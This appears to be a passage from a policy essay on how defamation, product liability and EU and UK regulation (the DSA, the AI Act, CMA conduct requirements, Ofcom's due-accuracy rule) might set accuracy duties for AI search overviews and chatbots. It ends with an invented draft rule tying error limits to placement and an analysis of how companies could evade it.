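Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It covers only information from "another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Google is clearly protected when it links to a false article, but it is much less clear whether it is protected when its AI writes a false sentence based on several articles.

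An AI company can argue that Section 230 protects it because its model only rearranges what others have written. That argument is more plausible for an overview that closely follows its sources than for one that invents a lawsuit. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside Section 230's protection. The court didn't decide the question, and OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230 in the Walters case.

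This is another form of the authorship question from Munich, and where the AI answer appears on the page is again irrelevant. If courts accept the argument that a model only rearranges other people's text, products that stay close to their sources will be the best protected. That would reward grounding, but it wouldn't help people harmed by a false source.

### When a wrong answer injures someone

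Defamation law protects the people an answer describes. A reader who falls ill after following a wrong answer needs a different kind of claim. In Europe, an obvious candidate is product liability, which requires the injured person to prove that a defective product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, even if people use it for free. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts deciding this must consider how the product is presented, including its labels and instructions, and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

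A lawyer could use this rule to argue that required reliability should depend on where an answer is displayed. A health answer at the top of a search page, with a barely visible notice, may lead people to expect more safety than an answer in an app that calls itself experimental. But presentation includes much more than placement. A company that advertised its chatbot as a reliable source of medical advice would also raise expectations, even though people had to open the chatbot to get an answer. Warnings have a limited effect because, according to the directive's introduction, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

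The larger obstacle is that the directive doesn't count information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar conclusion under the old rules in its 2021 *Krone* judgment. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who kept it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service and the paper was only its medium.

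An AI company will probably argue that its answers are like the newspaper's horseradish column. The injured person can reply that a program designed to answer questions malfunctions when it gives dangerous advice, whereas a newspaper still works as a newspaper whatever is printed in it. Both arguments are reasonable, and they apply equally to overviews and chatbots. The injured person's reply seems stronger when the software garbles a correct source than when it accurately repeats a false one.

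Suppose one of the liver test overviews led a man to miss his treatment. To win a lawsuit, he would have to persuade the court that the omission was a software defect rather than bad information, and that it made his illness worse. If he did, Google's presentation of the overview could help his case, but a court that followed *Krone* would not reach the question of presentation.

Product liability also covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. An overview that gives the wrong date for a film can't lead to a claim, however many people see it. An overview that ruins a publisher's reputation can't either, because only individuals can sue under the directive. The law therefore already depends partly on the stakes, while a court considers presentation as one of several factors after someone has been hurt.

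## Regulations that tie duties to audience size or use

A regulator, unlike a court, has to decide in advance which products its rules cover. The EU bases this mainly on how many people a service reaches and what a system is for. Britain has based it on a company's market power and, for broadcast news, on what the audience expects.

### The EU's threshold of 45 million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest duties form an exposure tier, a legal category that applies once a service passes a set number of users, in this case 45 million a month in the EU, or roughly one resident in ten. Companies count their own users and must publish the result at least every six months.

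The European Commission can then designate a search engine as "very large", which gives the company four months to prepare for extra duties. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a law firm's summary, covers most of them:

- *Risk assessment.* The company has to look for "systemic risks" in the design and use of its service. These include illegal content and harm to children, elections, public security, fundamental rights and people's physical or mental well-being. Slaughter and May, another law firm, adds that the company must do this every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
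- *Mitigation.* It has to respond to each risk with measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective".
- *Audits.* Independent auditors check every year whether it has complied.
- *Data access.* It has to give data to regulators and to researchers whom they have vetted.

These duties cover how a company handles risk, and the DSA sets no required accuracy rate. Suppose a search company finds that its AI sometimes gives the wrong deadline for registering to vote. If it documents the risk, takes reasonable steps to reduce it and passes its audit, it can comply even though some answers are still wrong. Similarly, the DSA sets no permitted share of illegal products for shopping apps. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission fined the shopping app Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from such products.

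Audience size determines whether a company has these duties, but under the list of risks, what it must do depends on how serious the possible harm is. A wrong drug dose could count as a risk to physical well-being, but a wrong film date would not, however many people read it.

Audience size is a sensible trigger for duties such as risk assessments and audits, because their costs are largely fixed and a larger audience justifies spending more on fixed costs. It doesn't affect the confidence threshold, where it cancels out. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates that compliance costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. At the higher figure, a service with 159 million users would pay about €1.60 per user, and one with 45 million would pay about €5.80. If the cost didn't shrink with the company, a service with a million users would pay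 €260 per user.

Whether a service meets the threshold depends on who counts as a user, though. The European Commission lists LinkedIn with 45.2 million logged-in users, barely above the threshold, and another 132.5 million visits by people who hadn't logged in. Zalando, a fashion retailer, has 74.5 million users for its shop as a whole but only 26.8 million for what other sellers offer there. A separate threshold for AI Overviews would raise the same problem, because someone who scrolls past an overview has been exposed to it but has hardly used it. Chatbot users are easier to count because the people who see an answer are mostly the people who asked for it.

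### ChatGPT joins the tier

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026).

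| Very large search engine | Monthly EU users declared | How people get AI answers there |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 364 million | Overviews by default, AI Mode mostly by choice |
| ChatGPT | 159.1 million | By opening an app or site |
| Bing | 119 million | Summaries by default |

The tier therefore doesn't depend on whether people chose to use a service, and a chatbot that they choose to open is in the same tier as a search engine whose overviews they can't turn off. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the newly designated services would be "held to a higher standard of scrutiny and accountability" because of their large impact. She didn't mention whether people had chosen them.

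The tier also treats some chatbots differently from others. As of 6 November, the Commission's list did not include Google's Gemini app or Anthropic's Claude. These duties therefore apply to ChatGPT but not to Claude, even when someone asks both the same question in the same way.

The Commission could apply the DSA to ChatGPT, even though the law was written before such chatbots were common, because it defines search engines broadly, as services that let people search "in principle, all websites" and return results "in any format". Verfassungsblog had argued for this reading in February, reasoning that a service's function matters more than whether it returns a list of links.

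Calling ChatGPT a platform instead of a search engine might have implied that its replies are somebody else's content, because platforms are generally not liable for what their users upload. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* describes this as a liability shield that OpenAI might have welcomed. The label would also have been hard to reconcile with the German rulings that treat AI text as the company's own statement.

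### The hybrid service problem

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. The 159.1 million figure covers only people who used the search function. It is unclear whether OpenAI's extra duties also cover replies the model writes without searching. The Commission had not published the decision itself by early November.

On a narrow reading, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers only some uses of ChatGPT. In an example from The Next Web, the DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT who the candidates are in a local election, but it may not apply if they then discuss whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, worries that its strongest duties don't cover risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency.

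A broader reading is also possible. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that OpenAI has to assess risks from its search service and from "related systems", which could include the chat function. They also note that the Commission has put only part of a service in the tier before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messages.

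The narrow reading would be bad for reliability because the strictest duties would cover the answers that ChatGPT bases on web pages but not those it writes without searching, which tend to contain more errors. OpenAI could also reduce its official user count by having ChatGPT search less often, though it would have to lose about 72% of its search users to fall below 45 million.

Placement does affect a company's duties under the DSA, but indirectly. A company that builds AI into a very large service takes on that service's duties for it at once, whereas a separate app first has to attract 45 million users of its own. xAI's Grok appears inside X, which has been in the top tier since 2023, so the Commission was able to open an investigation into Grok there in January 2026. AI Overviews were also added to a service already in that tier. Default answers will therefore often face stricter duties,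 because companies usually put them where the users already are.

Having both kinds of product in one tier could help settle the factual dispute, because vetted researchers will be able to request data from Google and OpenAI under the same rules. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaigning group, is already using this right to study whether overviews harm news sites, and someone could make a similar request about errors. Progress may be slow, though. PPC Land reports that applicants withdrew six of the first eight requests to Germany's regulator.

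Enforcement is also slow. Temu's fine came two years after its designation. If a case about wrong AI answers took that long, the company would probably have already replaced the models involved.

### The AI Act and the purpose of a system

The EU's AI Act bases duties mainly on a system's purpose. It bans some uses, places strict duties on "high-risk" ones and places much lighter duties on the rest. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk. Only high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the Act sets no general numerical threshold.

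These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI inside other products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to the Portuguese law firm VdA.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a bank that uses AI to assess her credit, and she asks Google whether the interest rate is fair. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require the bank's system to be appropriately accurate. The requirement probably won't apply to Google's AI Overview, because answering general questions isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Asking a chatbot instead wouldn't change that. Yet a wrong answer from Google could cost her as much as a wrong credit score.

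The AI Act is only a partial model for the view that reliability should depend on stakes. It classifies whole systems by their purpose, but a general search engine or chatbot answers both trivial and serious questions. A stakes-based standard for AI answers would have to classify the questions.

The Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and overviews. These rules depend on the models' capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Next Web reports that work on them has concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over AI. Ordinary errors, such as a wrong painkiller dose, are not dangers of this kind, so they can fall outside both sets of rules.

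### Britain's requirements for Google

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came closer to an accuracy duty for particular placements. It can impose "conduct requirements" on a company that has enough power in a market, and in October 2025 it decided that Google has such power in general search.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed that Google should have to credit the websites behind its AI answers, explain how it does so, and "ensure and measure the factuality" of the answers. The final version, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), appeared on 3 June without the reference to factuality metrics. The CMA gave several reasons:

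- AI answers are probabilistic and can't always be completely accurate.
- The figures might reveal commercially sensitive information to Google's rivals.
- If only Google published figures, nobody could compare them with those of other services, and Google would be at a disadvantage.
- The CMA had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services.

The point about comparison is the strongest. An error rate of 9% looks bad by itself, and readers might switch to a chatbot with a higher, unpublished rate. The last reason is weaker, because evidence about which service makes more errors will stay scarce as long as no company has to publish any. A duty on every large provider would address both points, but the CMA couldn't have imposed one here because its powers cover only companies it has designated, and OpenAI isn't one of them. The inherent randomness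 of AI answers is a reason not to demand perfection, but it doesn't prevent measuring an error rate.

Google must still explain the steps it takes to ensure and measure factuality. It must also take reasonable steps to credit websites clearly and accurately and give people a clear way to reach them. The CMA hopes this will help people check what they read, but the browsing records suggest few will.

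These duties cover Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the duty to credit sources does not cover its Gemini app. The distinction seems to be based on placement rather than on whether users chose the AI tool, since people mostly use AI Mode by choice. The CMA drew the line around the market that Google dominates. Google told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode increasingly work as a single experience, which would make it hard to justify different error limits for them.

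Publishers also gained the right to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search. This could have made AI Overviews less reliable if reputable news sites had opted out. Liu cites research showing that these sites block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, several times as often as sites that spread misinformation. But a week after Google opened the opt-out setting to every website, more than 99.5% of 14,871 sites that block AI crawlers were still appearing as sources.

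Another British rule covers where AI answers appear on the page. From 17 December 2026, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) will require Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria that don't discriminate between businesses. Its legal text, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, applies this to the ranking of ordinary results relative to AI features. Google will therefore need an objective reason to put an AI overview above the links. That reason could be relevance or quality, but the requirement sets no minimum for either.

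Google wanted freedom to experiment, and the CMA granted it a limited exemption. While Google works out where a new feature belongs on the page, it doesn't have to treat its own products and those of rivals equally. The exemption lasts only as long as strictly necessary, and normally no more than six months. A reliability rule could include a similar time limit, since a company might otherwise call a product experimental for years.

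### "Due accuracy" in broadcasting

British broadcasters already work under an accuracy standard that varies with the circumstances. Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires them to report news "with due accuracy". Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) explains that "due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. What is due can also depend on the type of channel, what the audience is likely to expect, and how clearly the broadcaster has signalled its approach. Broadcasters must meet a higher standard on matters of particular public interest.

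This is much like the combined view, which considers stakes first and then placement. For AI answers, it would require more care over a drug dose than a film date, and more care from a company that presents its text as dependable. An overview might well face a stricter standard than a chatbot, because people have long used Google to look things up. But that would depend on evidence about people's expectations, and the surveys so far don't compare what people expect from overviews and chatbots for the same question.

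The weakness of a rule based on expectations is that, if a clear signal lowers the standard, a company can put "AI can make mistakes" under every answer and then allow more mistakes. Product liability law guards against this by not letting a warning excuse a defective product, and a rule based on expectations would need a similar safeguard. For example, a warning could count only if tests showed that people who saw it acted on fewer wrong answers.

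Ofcom identifies news by features such as a newsreader who addresses the audience or a run of short stories, and deliberately doesn't define the term. A broadcaster therefore can't escape the rule just by calling a bulletin something else. A regulator could likewise judge an AI product by what people see and do rather than by whether its maker calls it Search, a mode or an assistant.

Ofcom's rule on corrections would be harder to copy. Under it, broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes on air, quickly and at a suitable time. A chatbot maker could do something similar by adding a correction to the conversation, where the user might find it later. But someone who read a wrong overview has closed the page and may never run that search again, so a correction there may not reach them. This is a modest argument for holding overviews to stricter standards, and it holds whether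 or not people trust them more.

### Four possible triggers

| Trigger | Nearest existing rule | Overview and chatbot giving the same wrong dose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience size | DSA | Same tier for Google Search and ChatGPT, less for smaller products | Misses small products that get risky questions |
| Use | AI Act | Probably no accuracy duty for either | Misses general-purpose products |
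| Placement | CMA's requirements for Google | Duties for overviews and AI Mode, fewer for the Gemini app | The boundary moves when a company redesigns its page |
| Audience expectation | Ofcom's due accuracy | Depends on what each company led people to expect | Companies can't easily predict what a regulator will require |

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate that depends on where an AI answer appears. The CMA came closest in its factuality proposal, where it asked Google to measure accuracy but set no minimum.

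The triggers also suit different duties. Audience size is a good reason to make a company pay for audits, while the seriousness of the question justifies allowing fewer errors. Setting a lower error limit for answers shown by default requires either evidence that their errors do more harm or the fairness argument that an answer nobody asked for should be more accurate.

### What a placement rule would have to define

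Someone who accepts that argument from fairness would need a rule that a regulator could enforce. The following draft is invented, and its limits come from the earlier example of the combined view:

1. *AI answer.* The rule covers text that a language model writes in reply to a search or question, or to summarize other material. Without the last part, it would miss notification summaries.
2. *Opt-in use.* An answer counts as opt-in only if the person's last action was a clear request for an AI answer and they could have got ordinary results just as easily. Anything else counts as default exposure.
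3. *Limits.* The regulator sorts questions by how much harm a wrong answer could do and sets a limit for each class. For tax deadlines, a company may make 20 errors per 1,000 opt-in answers and 10 per 1,000 default ones.
4. *Errors.* An answer is wrong if it states something false or leaves out something that would change what a careful reader does. A correction that readers have to click to see doesn't count.
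5. *Tests.* Independent auditors put the same real questions to every product and publish the results for each class.
6. *Withheld answers.* The company reports how often it withholds an answer in each class and what people see instead.
7. *Consequences.* A company that fails the default limit for a class stops showing those answers by default until it passes a new test.

The second clause would decide most cases. A typed follow-up in an "Ask anything" box would count as opt-in, since the ordinary links are still on the page. AI replies to uploaded photos would count as default, as would the AI answers pupils get when their school turns on Search. A voice assistant's answer would also count as default unless the person had asked for an AI to write it.

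The fourth clause counts omissions, so it would have caught the liver test overviews. It would also cause the most disputes, because auditors can disagree about what a careful reader needs to know. For the most serious subjects, the regulator would have to publish a list of required information in advance.

### How the rule could fail

Google could relabel a default as opt-in by greeting people with a large "Continue with AI" button and a small link to ordinary results. Everyone who pressed the button would, on paper, have requested AI. A regulator could measure the design's effect by having the company show a random group two equally prominent buttons. Suppose 80% choose AI with the large button and 30% with equal ones. Then about 50 of every 80 people in the "opt-in" group are there because of the design. The regulator could treat the product as a default whenever the gap is larger than,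 say, 10 percentage points. This rule would be quite easy to enforce because it only requires counting clicks, without judging whether any answer is true.

Setting a stricter error limit for overviews than for chat could increase the number of wrong answers if it pushes people into chat. Suppose a million people search for tax deadlines, and Google's overviews are wrong 1% of the time, the default limit. They give 10,000 wrong answers. Google then replaces the overviews with a button that opens AI Mode, where the limit is 2%, and relaxes its checks to match. If 60% of people press the button, they get 12,000 wrong answers, and the other 400,000 people get only links. Wrong answers would increase whenever more than half of the searchers pressed the button.

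The obvious fix is to apply the default limit to the first AI answer in any conversation that starts on a results page. But Google could then use the looser limit in AI Mode almost only for people who went there directly. In practice, the rule would be stricter for search companies than for chatbot companies, even when their users had made much the same choice.

Google could pass an audit it would otherwise fail by withholding answers to hard but useful questions. Suppose auditors ask about 2,000 tax deadlines. The overviews are wrong on 0.5% of the 1,800 easy questions (9 errors) and 8% of the 200 hard ones (16 errors), which are perhaps about people who live in one country and work in another. The overall error rate is 1.25%, so Google fails. If it withholds the hard answers, its rate falls to 0.5% and it passes easily.

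When answers are withheld, people with hard questions lose 184 right answers and avoid 16 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, and these people have no other source of information, withholding prevents 144 units of harm but loses 184 units of benefit. That leaves them worse off, and they probably needed help more than the others did. They could be better off if they had a good official page to use instead.

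A minimum answer rate would be a bad solution because it would force companies to answer when they are least sure. Publishing the figures on withheld answers at least shows the regulator which questions people can no longer get answered. The regulator could then require companies to show a link to the tax office or a phone number for those questions.

**Choosing easy test questions.** A company that can influence the test can make it easier instead of withholding anything. In the same example, a tenth of the real questions are hard. If only a twentieth of the test questions are hard, the measured error rate falls from 1.25% to 0.875% and the product passes without improving. Auditors should therefore draw questions at random from company records, keep them secret and replace them regularly. They should also submit them from ordinary accounts, so that the company can't recognize a test and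 take extra care.

Random sampling can't fully solve the problem, because the company's design affects what people ask. If Google sends people with hard questions to AI Mode for a year, fewer of those questions will appear in the records for ordinary Search. Using the same set of questions for both products would keep that shift from lowering the standard.

A legislator might limit the rule to services with at least 45 million users, as the DSA does. That would spare small companies, but size is a poor guide to accuracy. In NPR's test of foreign propaganda, most of Google's overviews were right, while DuckDuckGo's summaries did worse. DuckDuckGo isn't on the Commission's list, so the rule would cover Google's more accurate overviews but not DuckDuckGo's summaries. People who switch to a smaller search engine would also get less protection without being told.

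An accuracy test can cost far less than full compliance with the DSA. If checking an answer costs €20, an audit of 3,200 answers costs €64,000, which many small companies could afford. For drug doses, checking 23,500 answers at the same price would cost €470,000 for each placement, and qualified pharmacists would probably charge more. A regulator could write one set of questions for everyone and pay to check small companies' answers, while large companies pay for their own checks.
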